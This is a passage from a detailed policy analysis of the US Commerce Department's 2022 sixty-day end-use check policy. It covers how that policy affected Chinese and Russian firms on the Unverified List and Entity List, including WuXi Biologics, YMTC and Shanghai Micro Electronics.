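BIS has promised only to start the listing process when either deadline passes. This makes little difference for the Unverified List, because BIS can finish that process alone, but it matters a good deal for the Entity List, where Commerce has one vote on the committee that decides listings and needs two other departments for a majority. Axelrod's memorandum bound his own staff and nobody at State, Defense or Energy. A State Department official might oppose a listing to avoid a quarrel before a summit, and a Defense official might want the company listed even if it passed a check.

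The regulation also allows a listing without requiring one. A host government's refusal "may" place a company at significant risk, and the committee "may" then list it. Under the new example, the members must be concerned enough to believe that reviewing sales to the company in advance would help BIS prevent violations. The regulation does not define "sustained", so the committee could act on a refusal shorter than 120 days or tolerate a much longer one.

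The committee also decides how strict each entry is. A company listed only because of its government's conduct could in principle receive case-by-case review instead of the usual presumption of denial, and the new example mentions license conditions as well as refusals.

Before any proposal reaches the committee, BIS decides when to request a check, which starts the first clock, and whether the government or the company was responsible for the failure. It can also extend a deadline when extenuating circumstances explain the delay, which Axelrod expected to be "rare". In the autumn of 2022, a COVID lockdown in the company's city would presumably have qualified.

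Axelrod's public statement that day was looser than his memorandum. As quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022), he said that BIS would use the Unverified List when a government prevented timely checks and the Entity List "if the delay is extreme enough". Because an extreme delay is a different test from a sixty-day one, the statement left room for BIS to let the second deadline pass without acting and still claim to be following the policy.

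Many readers thought the threat was firmer than it was. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) correctly called the policy one of "automatic consideration" for listing, but then described designation itself as following each deadline. Export Compliance Daily likewise reported that BIS would move an unchecked company to the Entity List after the second sixty days. This misunderstanding probably helped BIS, because a supplier that expects an automatic listing will start looking for other customers earlier than one that expects a committee to decide, and the Chinese company will feel the loss sooner.

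BIS's internal guidance is also less strict than the memorandum, because it leaves nominations to the Unverified List to staff judgment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that few unverified checks relating to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2023 led to a listing, and almost all of that year fell after Axelrod signed the memorandum. Staff may still have followed the first deadline, because it applies only when a government is to blame, and many of those checks may have failed because of the company. But the finding suggests that an unfinished check seldom led to a listing without a further decision by someone at BIS.

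### The 31 additions and nine removals

The regulation also added 31 parties to the Unverified List and removed nine, all in China. The best-known addition was Yangtze Memory Technologies Co. (YMTC) of Wuhan, a state-owned company and China's largest maker of NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and laptops. According to the law firm WSGR, Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner had pressed BIS for years to put YMTC on the Entity List because of its links to the Chinese government and military. Hughes Hubbard noted that lawmakers had also criticized YMTC's business ties with Apple.

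YMTC faced a second restriction that day. The new chip rule required a license for any item under the EAR that an exporter knew would be used to make chips at a Chinese plant producing flash memory with 128 or more layers, and YMTC was already producing such memory. This was a bigger problem for YMTC than the Unverified List's paperwork. YMTC's place on the Unverified List depended on an inspection, but an inspection could not free it from the chip rule.

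Most of the other additions were less prominent. Five were universities or research institutes, including ShanghaiTech University, the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology and the Institute of Chemistry of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Six of the others appear from their names to have worked in lasers or optics, and four in testing or metrology. The summary at the start of the rule lists the whole University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the entry that took legal effect, at the end of the rule, lists only its School of Chemical Sciences.

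BIS removed the nine entities, including Wuxi Biologics, Wuxi Turbine Blade and the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science, after completed checks. Akin Gump found that BIS had listed two of the nine in April 2019 and seven in February 2022, so those seven came off the list within eight months. Judging by their names, at least eight of the nine are in Anhui or Jiangsu, two neighboring provinces. Inspectors may have made most of the visits on a few trips. If so, the removals are evidence that MOFCOM would admit inspectors to some places, but not yet that it had reopened the whole country.

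BIS announced removals alongside the additions and the deadlines, which showed companies that an end-use check could get them off the list. It gave the same general reason for all 31 additions, without specifying why each company was listed. That reason covers a ministry's failure to respond as well as a company's own failings.

The second sixty-day deadline applies only to a company that BIS listed because of its government. Trade lawyers who read the same documents within weeks of their publication disagreed about which companies faced the December deadline. Akin Gump and Edwards concluded that outsiders could not tell, while WSGR assumed that all 31 did.

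The uncertainty affected the parties differently. MOFCOM probably knew most of the answer, since it had received the requests and knew which ones it had left unanswered. A listed company might not know whether to lobby the ministry or search its own records for a missing invoice. Its suppliers knew least and had to allow for the worst case, so a cautious one might treat every company on the list as two months from the Entity List. This would put pressure on more companies than the policy itself did.

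But BIS's silence about why it had listed each company made the threat less credible over time. If a company was still on the Unverified List in January 2023, an observer could not tell whether BIS had failed to enforce its deadline, had granted an extension or had never started the clock for that company. A government deciding whether to obstruct the next check would want to know how often BIS had followed through, but without the reasons for each listing it could be sure only about the cases it had handled itself. Publishing those reasons would have fixed this, but it would also have forced BIS to accuse Beijing publicly, company by company, while asking for its cooperation.

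### Whether companies pay for their government's conduct

One objection to the policy is that it penalizes companies for their government's actions. According to WSGR, many Chinese companies had said that Beijing's policies kept them from completing checks. The claim was plausible, given MOFCOM's 2007 ban on unapproved visits. Winston & Strawn pointed out that a buyer could be at risk under the new policy even if it was willing and able to host a check. Such a company could lose its American suppliers despite having signed a UVL statement promising to cooperate and having kept its equipment where it said it would.

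BIS wrote into the regulation that the circumstances might be outside the company's control, and acknowledged in its explanation that the government's actions could create the risk. It argued that fault does not matter. The EAR control where American goods go, and if BIS cannot find out where they went, the risk is the same whether the buyer or a ministry blocked the check. On this view, a listing is a precaution, like a bank's refusal to lend to an applicant whose income it cannot confirm.

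This is a good answer for the Unverified List. BIS has run the list on the same principle from the beginning, and in 2002 it told exporters that it might add names where it could not complete a check (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002). The burden is moderate, which is appropriate when BIS knows only that it has not seen the goods.

Adding the company to the Entity List is harder to defend in this way. Between the first deadline and the second, BIS learns nothing new about the company, whose honesty, equipment and customers may not have changed. The only difference is that the government has kept refusing. If the danger justified only a signed statement on day 60, BIS needs a further reason to impose a near-embargo two months later.

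One possible reason is that a refusal is evidence about the buyer, but that depends on how selectively the government refuses. Suppose that 10 of 100 Chinese buyers are diverting goods. If MOFCOM blocks all 100 checks, a blocked buyer has a 10 percent chance of being a diverter, the same as before the refusal. If MOFCOM admits inspectors to 80 honest buyers and blocks the other 20, including all 10 diverters, the chance for a blocked buyer is 50 percent. For most of the two years before October 2022, MOFCOM seems to have allowed almost no checks, so a refusal was very weak evidence about any particular buyer. Refusals would become stronger evidence once MOFCOM allowed visits again but still blocked some.

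BIS could also argue that inspections deter diversion. Buyers who know that an officer may visit have a reason to keep the machine where it belongs, and that reason weakens for all of them when checks stop. The risk from each buyer then rises over time, even if no buyer has done anything wrong. This argument supports some escalation, but officers check such a small share of shipments that the loss of deterrence can hardly explain the difference between the two lists.

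The second deadline makes more sense as pressure on the host government. MOFCOM could ignore a request without consequence, and BIS had little direct leverage over it. Threatening YMTC or a university chemistry department gave Chinese institutions with influence in Beijing a reason to want the visits to happen. The deadline also stopped a government from shielding a diverter indefinitely with no consequence beyond some paperwork. This is a respectable purpose for an export control, but it burdens companies in order to change the government's behavior, which is the basis of the objection.

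BIS does sometimes threaten countries as well as companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, its chip rule of November 2026, warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls, in addition to listings for the foreign parties involved. This puts more of the blame on the government responsible. But a measure against all of China would not have been fairer to Chinese companies in 2022, because it would also have hit the nine that had just passed their checks, while listing only companies with unfinished checks spares the others.

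The process for leaving the Entity List is the hardest part of the policy to justify. A listed company that finally receives an end-use check and passes can expect BIS to begin removing it, but removal must be unanimous, so a department with other reasons to distrust the company can block it. If BIS meant the listing only as a precaution against an unverified buyer, a favorable check ought to end it, as it normally does on the Unverified List. Axelrod could not promise this in the memorandum because he had no authority over the other departments' votes.

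### The memorandum's status in 2026

The memorandum is probably still in force, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not said so clearly. It appears in *Enforcement Policy Memoranda*, an undated index on the BIS website. Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, a page with guidance from late 2025 or later, describes the second deadline in the present tense, stating that Entity List proceedings are triggered if a host government blocks a check for sixty days after an Unverified List placement. A firm that advises exporters has good reason to notice if the policy lapses, though it may be repeating a familiar summary.

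The Trump administration has also been willing to reject its predecessor's export policies openly. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Biden administration's rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips, and formally did so in November 2026. It does not appear to have announced anything similar about the sixty-day policy. In its May 2026 reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS complained that the previous administration had enforced export controls too weakly, which would give it little reason to abandon one of that administration's tougher measures.

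There is some weak evidence to the contrary. The inspector general's audit of checks in China listed the internal guidance the auditors had reviewed, including a 2011 manual on conducting checks and targeting guidelines from January 2025, but not the 2022 memorandum. However, the audit concerned how BIS tracked and closed its checks, so the auditors had no particular need to consult a policy on foreign governments. A BIS guidance page updated in May 2025 or later has a heading for enforcement policy memoranda with no titles beneath it, but this could be due to the page's design.

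Formally withdrawing the memorandum would leave section 744.11 in place. The committee could still list a company because its government had blocked a check, but BIS would have no announced deadline for proposing the listing. David Peters, who now holds Axelrod's old post, could also leave the memorandum in place and send the committee no proposals. The companies concerned would struggle to tell these situations apart, because BIS does not publish its requests for checks or disclose when it decides against proposing a listing.

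## Chinese companies checked and removed from the Unverified List in 2022 and 2023

Between October 2022 and August 2023, BIS removed 62 Chinese parties from the Unverified List because they had passed end-use checks: nine in October, 26 in December and 27 the following August. MOFCOM had nearly stopped approving visits in 2020 but was letting inspectors in again, a change US officials credited to the sixty-day policy. The dates support that explanation for many of the removals but not all, because the visits began before the policy existed.

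### WuXi Biologics, February to December 2022

On February 7, 2022, BIS put two subsidiaries of the drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics on the Unverified List, one in the city of Wuxi and one in Shanghai. In a statement published by Pharmaceutical Outsourcing, *WuXi Biologics Releases Statement Regarding US Commerce Announcement*, the company said it imported controlled American hollow fiber filters and controllers for bioreactors, the vessels in which it grows cells. The Commerce Department had approved these purchases for ten years. The company added that it used all of the equipment itself and resold none, which is what an end-use check is meant to confirm.

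WuXi Biologics expected the listing to have no effect on its business. According to Digital Journal, its shares fell by as much as 32 percent in Hong Kong the next day and were down 23 percent, at HK$62.25, when the company suspended trading. Freifeld (2022) put the lost market value at HK$77 billion ($9.9 billion) in *Exclusive-Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified' trade list*. Shares in WuXi AppTec, a sister company that BIS had not listed, also fell, according to BioSpace's *WuXi’s Shares Plunge as Commerce Dept. Adds it to “Unverified List*.

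The cost of signing UVL statements cannot explain a loss of that size. Investors were presumably pricing in the chance that Washington would take further action against the company or its whole industry. The fall gave WuXi Biologics a strong reason to press MOFCOM for a visit, eight months before BIS announced any deadline. Axelrod also presented the February listings as a signal to Beijing that scheduling checks was important.

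The company said it would welcome inspectors at any time. It expected a visit in April, but a COVID-19 outbreak disrupted the plan. On June 16 it told investors that it hoped to resolve the listing of one subsidiary by September and the other by the end of the year, a forecast that was off by only a week.

An export control officer inspected the Wuxi site in the last week of June. On June 30 a Commerce official told a conference in Washington that there had been "some end-use check movement this week in Wuxi", and hoped that an officer could go to Anhui province next, in the coming weeks. When the news reached the market on July 5, the company's shares rose as much as 12.2 percent, although nobody outside the government knew the result yet.

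BIS removed the Wuxi subsidiary on October 7, about 100 days after the visit. Most of the other eight parties it removed that day were in Anhui or in cities near Wuxi, which fits the itinerary the official had described. BioProcess International reported after the October removal that the company was still working with the authorities to schedule the second check, at the Shanghai subsidiary. An officer must have visited within the next two months, because BIS removed that subsidiary on December 16.

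The two subsidiaries had the same owner and went on the list on the same day, so they allow a small comparison of waits before and after the deadlines. The Wuxi site waited more than four months for its visit, with no deadline in force. The Shanghai site had waited eight months when BIS announced its deadlines, and it received a visit about two months later. This is only modest evidence that the deadlines sped up visits, because Shanghai had spent much of the spring under lockdown and MOFCOM may have been working through a queue of cities.

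### The December 2022 removals and the figure of 25

BIS released two rules on December 15, 2022, both effective the next day. One amended the Unverified List, and the other added 36 parties to the Entity List, 35 in China and one in Japan. Reports differed on how many Chinese parties BIS had removed from the Unverified List, because two companies were moved from it to the Entity List.

| Parties removed from the Unverified List | Number | Reason |
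|---|---|---|
| Chinese parties, including Shanghai Micro Electronics | 26 | Passed a check |
| A Pakistani chemical company | 1 | Passed a check |
| Russian parties | 9 | Moved to the Entity List because Russia had blocked checks |
| **Total in the Unverified List rule** | **36** | |
| YMTC, in the Entity List rule | 1 | Moved to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to checks |

The first four rows come from the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). The 36 removals in that rule are a different group from the 36 Entity List additions in the other rule, although Shanghai Micro Electronics is in both.

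The 27 Chinese removals in press reports are the 26 cleared Chinese parties plus YMTC. Two of the 27, YMTC and Shanghai Micro Electronics, went onto the Entity List the same day. The other 25 were on neither list, and they are the "net total" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the two rules, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022).

The Business Standard's *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*, a Reuters report, attributed all 27 removals to successful site visits, which overcounts by one. The Bureau of Industry and Security described YMTC's removal as a conforming change that followed from its new Entity List entry, and did not claim to have verified the company. The best measure of Chinese cooperation is 26 removals, including that of Shanghai Micro Electronics, which had also received an inspector and passed.

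Eleven of the 26 had been on the Unverified List only since October 7, including ShanghaiTech University, the Institute of Chemistry of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing Naura Magnetoelectric Technology. The other 15 had been listed earlier. Judging by their names, the 26 were spread across much more of the country than the nine parties cleared in October, with sites in places including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Guangxi, Hubei and the northeastern city of Changchun. If MOFCOM had been deliberately confining inspectors to Anhui and Jiangsu, it had evidently stopped.

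### The August 2023 removals and Raimondo's visit

On August 21, 2023, BIS announced that it was removing another 33 parties that had passed checks. Twenty-seven were in China, and the other six were in Indonesia, Pakistan, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The rule contains 35 removals because BIS also deleted two Russian companies that had been on the Entity List since June 2022.

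Eleven of the 27 Chinese parties were among the 31 that BIS had listed in October 2022, on the day it announced the policy. Their removal brought the total cleared from those 31 to 22. BIS had moved another, YMTC, to the Entity List. The remaining eight, including the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products, appear in neither group of removals.

These dates also bear on how strictly BIS applied its second deadline, December 6, 2022. Outsiders had been unsure which of the 31 parties faced it. Kurland later testified that BIS had listed 31 Chinese parties "for failure to schedule timely end-use checks", which implies that the deadline applied to all of them. (He dated the listings to 2023, apparently meaning the fiscal year, since his total of 63 additions matches the 31 of October 2022 plus the 32 in *Commerce Adds 32 Entities In Eleven Countries To Unverified List* (Bureau of Industry and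 Security, 2023).) Yet 11 of the 31 stayed on the Unverified List for more than eight months after the deadline, and BIS then cleared them.

BIS probably gave MOFCOM extra time once the ministry had started to cooperate. Officers may instead have visited all 11 companies before December 6, leaving BIS to finish the paperwork, but this is less likely because BIS had processed the first 11 within weeks. Allowing extra time would have been a sensible way to use the threat, because moving companies to the Entity List while their visits were being arranged would have punished Beijing for complying.

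The August announcement attracted attention mainly for its timing. BIS made it on a Monday, and the next day MOFCOM announced that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo would visit China from August 27 to 30, according to The Star's *27 Chinese entities taken off US ‘unverified’ list* (2023). *US' removal of 27 Chinese entities from 'unverified list' far from enough* (2023), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited Bloomberg's description of the move as "an apparent olive branch". OSW, a Polish research institute, saw the removal as the kind of concession Beijing hoped for in return for receiving senior American visitors.

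BIS controls when it publishes a removal, so it could have hurried or held back a batch of finished cases to suit Raimondo's trip. It could not have produced the visits that way, because MOFCOM had to schedule them earlier. Once a company passes, the regulation also commits BIS to removing it. The same batch included six parties outside China that had no connection with the trip. The timing is therefore good evidence that BIS wanted a friendly gesture in August, but weak evidence about why MOFCOM had admitted the inspectors. The gesture seems to have achieved little, since *Top Biden official visits China to reboot trade ties* (McDonald, 2023) reported that the talks failed to ease the stand-off.

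### How each government explained the removals

Estevez was the most cautious of the American officials. On December 6, 2022, he said that MOFCOM had been "more forthcoming", but added that this was not the first such change of attitude and that whether BIS had achieved its goal depended on how long the change lasted. Export Compliance Daily reported that he declined to say whether officers had checked any particular company. His caution was reasonable, since American officials had also praised China's cooperation in the first year of the 2004 understanding.

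Nine days later, Axelrod said the policy was "yielding results". He cited the 25 Chinese companies as proof that cooperation gets a company off the list, and the nine Russian ones as proof that refusal has consequences. The following summer, the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed in *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) that the policy "led directly to the scheduling of end-use checks" in China, where requests had previously met long delays.

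In January 2024, Kurland testified that BIS had completed over 130 checks in China in the year after it announced the policy, nearly twice as many as it had probably made in a typical year before the stoppage. In the same twelve months, BIS removed 53 Chinese parties from the Unverified List after successful checks, in two rounds in December 2022 and August 2023. If each party was checked once, more than half of the checks were at companies that had never been on the list or were not removed in those two rounds. MOFCOM was apparently also admitting inspectors to companies that BIS had not publicly named.

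Kurland did not give the results of the completed checks, some of which may have been unfavorable. He may also have counted Hong Kong, where checks had gone ahead more freely. If so, the recovery on the mainland was smaller than the total suggests, and the inspector general's yearly counts have the same problem.

WuXi Biologics (2022) said in its October announcement that its Wuxi subsidiary was checked in June, so Kurland was wrong to say that China had allowed no checks in the two years before the policy. The August 2023 press release is more accurate, since it mentions delays and not a ban.

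MOFCOM welcomed each round of removals but did not concede that pressure had produced it. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) reports that after the October round, an official attributed the nine removals to "joint efforts" and said that sincere cooperation and mutual benefit could produce solutions for both sides' companies. The same official called the 31 new listings and the new chip controls an act of "scientific and technological hegemony".

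The ministry responded similarly in December. Xinhua's *China opposes US placing 36 Chinese entities on export controls 'entity list'* (2022) reports that a spokesperson welcomed the 25 removals as a sign that the two sides could settle specific concerns through communication and mutual respect, but condemned the Entity List additions as "economic bullying". In August 2023, there were no new Entity List additions to protest against, and the ministry's comment was entirely friendly. Wang's *US' adjustment of Unverified List serves both countries* (2023) reports the ministry as saying that the removals served the common interests of both countries.

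None of the three statements, as reported in English, mentions that American officials had inspected Chinese sites. A government that had given in to a threat would probably not announce it, so the ministry's silence is not evidence against the American account. The wording suggests one reason the ministry tolerated cooperation. BIS asked for visits but not for a public concession, so the ministry could present the outcome to Chinese companies as relief it had negotiated for them.

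### Whether the deadlines caused the change

The deadlines came too late to have caused the June 2022 visits or the nine removals of October 7. The pressure in those months most likely came from the Unverified List itself and the alarm it caused among investors. The deadlines could explain the increase that followed. BIS cleared nine Chinese parties in the eight months after the February listings, then 26 in about two months.

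Officers must have made nearly all of the 26 visits before China dropped most of its pandemic restrictions on December 7, 2022, because the docket number of the December rule suggests that BIS had completed it by December 9. The Commerce official who announced the Wuxi visit in June 2022 blamed China's COVID-19 rules for most of the delay over the previous two years, so reopening must have made visits easier. But the official also said that MOFCOM had passed up some chances to hold checks.

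The pace of visits also suggests that pandemic restrictions weren't the main obstacle, because it apparently didn't rise after China reopened. By BIS's account, MOFCOM scheduled all 26 visits after October 7, or nearly three a week until December 9. If BIS completed about 130 checks in the full year, it made about two and a half a week in the remaining ten months, after the reopening. This comparison isn't conclusive, because BIS had only two officers in Beijing, who may already have been working at capacity, and a huge wave of infections followed the reopening. Still, the pandemic explanation fits the later visits much better than the visits behind the December removals.

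Friendlier relations between the US and China could explain some of the end-use checks in both periods. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali on November 14, 2022, and Xi's government may have wanted to offer some practical cooperation around the meeting. In the summer of 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and climate envoy John Kerry all visited Beijing before Raimondo did.

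The state of US-China relations is a poor explanation for the autumn of 2022 as a whole. On October 7 the United States had imposed its most severe chip controls on China. If China's commerce ministry had been adjusting inspections to the state of relations, it would have had strong reason to stop them, but it allowed more. When news of the December removals leaked, Alper and Freifeld reported for Reuters that the move might not signal a broader thaw, and BIS put YMTC on the Entity List the next day. Relations deteriorated further in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon and Blinken postponed his trip to China.

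MOFCOM admitted an inspector to Shanghai Micro Electronics, which The Business Standard described as China's only lithography company. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto chips, and few industrial sites in China matter more to its technology policy. Many of the cleared parties look easy for Beijing to open, including several universities, a food control center in Dandong and many small optics firms. But BIS chose the companies, so MOFCOM could refuse a site but could not substitute an easier one. It opened at least 22 of the 31 on the October list.

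That evidence rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not a subtler one. An end-use check covers particular American goods, not everything a company does. An officer inspecting one measuring instrument at a lithography company may learn nothing about its lithography, especially if the company had advance notice and a ministry official is present. MOFCOM might also have prevented checks at a few sites where the goods had been diverted. The eight parties not cleared by August 2023 could include such cases, though some may be firms that BIS could not find or that could not produce their paperwork.

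This last possibility is compatible with the American account. Beijing may have responded to the deadlines by opening every site where it had little to hide. That would have raised the number of checks and removed many companies from the list, but left the worst cases uninspected. A count of visits, even one as high as 130, cannot rule this out.

The February 2022 listings probably restarted the visits, and the deadlines probably made them much more frequent that autumn. The evidence that the deadlines had an effect is weaker for 2023, because pandemic restrictions had ended and relations improved from the summer. Cooperation was also incomplete throughout. BIS added 14 Chinese parties to the Unverified List in March 2023. In December it removed four more and, within days, added another 13 because it could not verify them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS did not say how many of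 these failures MOFCOM caused.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The public record mostly gives the dates when BIS published its rules. The dates of the requests and visits would be much more informative, because the explanations imply different patterns in them.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect in the records |
|---|---|
| Sixty-day deadlines | Waits shorten from October 2022, with many visits shortly before the sixtieth day |
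| End of pandemic restrictions | Visits avoid cities with outbreaks in late 2022 and increase once infections subside in early 2023 |
| Diplomatic thaw | Visits fall after the balloon incident in February 2023 and rise again from June |
| Opening only harmless sites | Refusals and long delays cluster at companies with the most sensitive American goods |

Monthly totals of requests and visits would provide much of the evidence needed to test the first three explanations, and BIS could release them without naming any company. The fourth is harder for outsiders to test because they would need a list of the sites that MOFCOM refused or delayed and the goods BIS wanted to see there. Publishing that list would show buyers in China which shipments the United States was worried about.

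## The December 2022 Entity List additions of Russian firms, YMTC and Shanghai Micro Electronics

On December 15, 2022, BIS announced that it was removing 26 cleared Chinese parties from the Unverified List and adding nine Russian firms to the Entity List, the first additions under its policy on blocked checks. A separate rule added 36 other parties to the Entity List, nearly all of them Chinese. Two of these, YMTC and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had been on the Unverified List. BIS added them for reasons other than blocked checks, but their listings still raised doubts about what a Chinese company gained by letting inspectors in.

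### The nine Russian firms

The nine Russian entities were Alliance EG, Intercom, Nasosy Ampika, Nuclin, Security 2 Business Academy, Tavrida Microelectronics, VIP Technology, the Far Eastern branch of the state port company Rosmorport, and SDB IRE RAS, apparently a design bureau of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The only reason BIS gave in the Federal Register for adding them was that the Russian government had prevented a successful end-use check for sixty days or more. BIS did not accuse any of the nine of misconduct.

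Sellers need a license to supply these companies with any item subject to the EAR, no license exceptions apply, and officials review applications under a policy of denial. That policy is stricter than the presumption of denial common on the Entity List, which an applicant can try to overcome.

The listing changed little in practice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began requiring licenses for controlled goods going anywhere in Russia, and officials were already refusing most applications before the listing. The policy of denial for the nine firms comes from section 746.8 of the EAR, part of those countrywide controls. The firms mainly lost access to low-technology goods that the countrywide controls did not yet cover, and few American sellers would still deal with them. Nine days earlier, Estevez had said that American companies "walked away from billions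 of dollars of assets in Russia", as Export Compliance Daily reported.

Moscow had just as little reason to allow the checks. A Russian firm that passed one would have left the Unverified List but stayed under the countrywide controls. The Russian government would have gained almost nothing by admitting American officials during a war in which the United States was arming Ukraine. BIS was also badly placed to make the visits. Kurland listed the nine foreign cities where its officers were posted in January 2024, and none was in Russia.

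BIS still announced the nine listings only nine days after the December 6 deadline, so the End-User Review Committee must have had the cases ready. BIS was more patient with the Chinese parties still awaiting clearance. This difference in treatment is defensible because MOFCOM was arranging visits and Moscow was not. But BIS had enforced its deadline only where doing so did the United States no harm, so Beijing could learn little about the risk to a large Chinese customer of American industry.

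BIS said it moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List within a year of announcing the policy. Kurland reported this in January 2024 but did not say how many companies there were. By then the Entity List included more than 900 Russian parties, over 600 of them added since 2020, so blocked end-use checks can explain only a small part of the restrictions on Russian buyers.

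### The stated reasons for listing YMTC and SMEE

On November 14, 2022, Axelrod confirmed that the new measure applied to YMTC, the 30 other Chinese parties listed with it, and 50 companies already on the list, which answered a question trade lawyers had disagreed about in October. All of them were at risk of moving to the Entity List "as soon as December 6", according to Euronews (2022). The confusion about YMTC arose because it moved nine days after that deadline, so Axelrod seemed to have carried out his threat. Even *U.S. Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022), an alert by the law firm Wiley, introduced all the day's additions as moves "in concert with" the policy on checks, before correctly separating the two rules.

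BIS said in its press release that it was adding both companies for reasons "not related to the prevention of an end-use check". It repeated this for each company in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), which gives the grounds for adding them.

The US government added YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage Electronic to the list. It had information that the three might divert items to parties already on the Entity List, including Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. It added SMEE and the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernization. Supplying any of the five with any item subject to the EAR requires a license, with a presumption of denial.

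BIS published no evidence for either claim. Reuters had already reported that YMTC was under investigation for allegedly supplying Huawei with chips without a license. In November 2022, the analysis firm TechInsights found YMTC's newest memory, with 232 layers, inside a storage drive sold by Hikvision, according to Asia Times. The finding does not show that YMTC sold the chips to Hikvision directly or broke any rule.

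BIS's concerns about diversion included YMTC's sales of its own products. An end-use check would have been a poor way to settle this, because an officer could find every American machine in its declared place in Wuhan and still not know who was buying the memory chips made on it.

In the rule, BIS attributed the other additions to the End-User Review Committee, but YMTC's group to "the agencies represented on" the committee. Perhaps senior officials decided the case above the committee's usual level, which would fit the political attention YMTC had received. The different wording may equally be a quirk of drafting.

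### Pressure from Congress

The campaign against YMTC began before the sixty-day policy. On July 28, 2022, seven senators from both parties, including then majority leader Chuck Schumer, wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo asking her to put the company on the Entity List (Office of Senator Rubio, 2022). They said that YMTC supplied Huawei and had received at least $24 billion in state subsidies, and that its parent company supplied the Chinese military, but they did not mention end-use checks.

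Much of the letter concerned competition. The senators cited forecasts that YMTC's expansion would push profit margins across the flash memory industry to minus 38 percent by 2026 and drive other producers out of the market. Instead, there was a global shortage of memory chips in 2026. No inspection could have resolved the senators' complaint about competition, because it would have applied to YMTC as a subsidized company even if it had obeyed every export rule.

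Apple's interest in YMTC's chips added to the pressure. In September, Representative Michael McCaul said there was "credible evidence" that YMTC was breaking export control laws by selling to Huawei, and warned that Apple would be passing its know-how to YMTC, according to The Irish Times' *US lawmakers warn Apple on using Chinese group's chips in new iPhone* (2022). Schumer had also raised YMTC privately with Raimondo.

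In 2026, *Citing Core National Security and Economic Reasons*, from Senator Schumer's office, credited YMTC's listing to his advocacy. Politicians often claim credit for decisions that officials would have made anyway, and BIS had its own reason to act because of the investigation into sales to Huawei. But senior members of both parties were demanding the listing, and BIS would have found it hard to leave YMTC off the Entity List because of one successful site visit.

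### Whether inspectors entered YMTC

In early December 2022, China seemed to have let US officials inspect YMTC. Shilov, in *China Relents, Lets U.S. Export Control Inspect 3D NAND Maker YMTC*, cited the Financial Times in reporting that Beijing had made an exception for YMTC and some other companies. But the only official he quoted was Estevez, whose general remarks about MOFCOM's change in attitude did not mention YMTC.

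Pan reported in *Tech war* in November that a BIS delegate from the Beijing embassy would travel that week to Wuhan, where YMTC is based. Two other parties from the October list, Wuhan Juhere Photonic and the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products, were also based there. Juhere came off the Unverified List in December after passing a check, so the trip may have been for Juhere alone.

The way BIS removed YMTC from the Unverified List is better evidence. BIS removed SMEE because it had verified the company, but removed YMTC only because it does not keep a company on both the Unverified List and the Entity List. If YMTC had passed a check by then, BIS would presumably have treated it the same way as SMEE. Most likely no officer had completed a favorable check at YMTC, though one may have visited without reaching a result.

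### YMTC after the listing

Before YMTC was added to the Entity List, four leading American makers of chipmaking equipment had already stopped working with it because of the October 7 chip rule, according to Shilov. The listing extended the restrictions to ordinary goods and made it harder to obtain a license for anything else. BNN Bloomberg (2024) attributed YMTC's loss of the latest manufacturing hardware to the listing and the broader controls together, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

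YMTC also lost Apple as a potential customer. Apple had been evaluating YMTC's memory for iPhones sold in China, and by October 2022 it had reportedly certified the company's 128-layer chips but not yet used them in production. Seven senators said in 2026 that Apple "thought better of it" after scrutiny from Congress. That scrutiny began months before the listing, so the listing may only have confirmed a decision Apple was already making.

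YMTC stayed in business after it was added to the Entity List. In August 2026 the Shanghai exchange accepted its application to sell shares on the STAR Market, the exchange's board for technology companies (TechNode, *NAND maker YMTC's RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted*, 2026). YMTC hopes to raise 33 billion yuan ($4.9 billion) for research and better production lines. The acceptance started the formal review, and the share sale still needed final approval.

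YMTC remained on the Entity List in the summer of 2026 and was also on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips*. From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy products containing its chips. The senators wrote to Apple because it was reportedly testing memory from another Chinese maker, CXMT, and they asked it to rule out both suppliers.

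### The 21 AI chip entities

The largest group of Chinese additions on December 15 was 21 organizations that BIS described as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips. Ten were companies in the Cambricon group, a chip designer that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most of the others belonged to or worked with CETC, a state-owned defense electronics conglomerate. The academy's Institute of Computing Technology was also among the 21. BIS said all 21 had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of military modernization, and were part of, or close to, government bodies supporting the Chinese military.

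BIS treated them more harshly than YMTC. Besides the usual license requirement, it applied a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A chip factory in a third country that uses American machines may therefore need a US license to make Cambricon's processors. Cambricon's shares fell 6 percent when trading opened the next morning.

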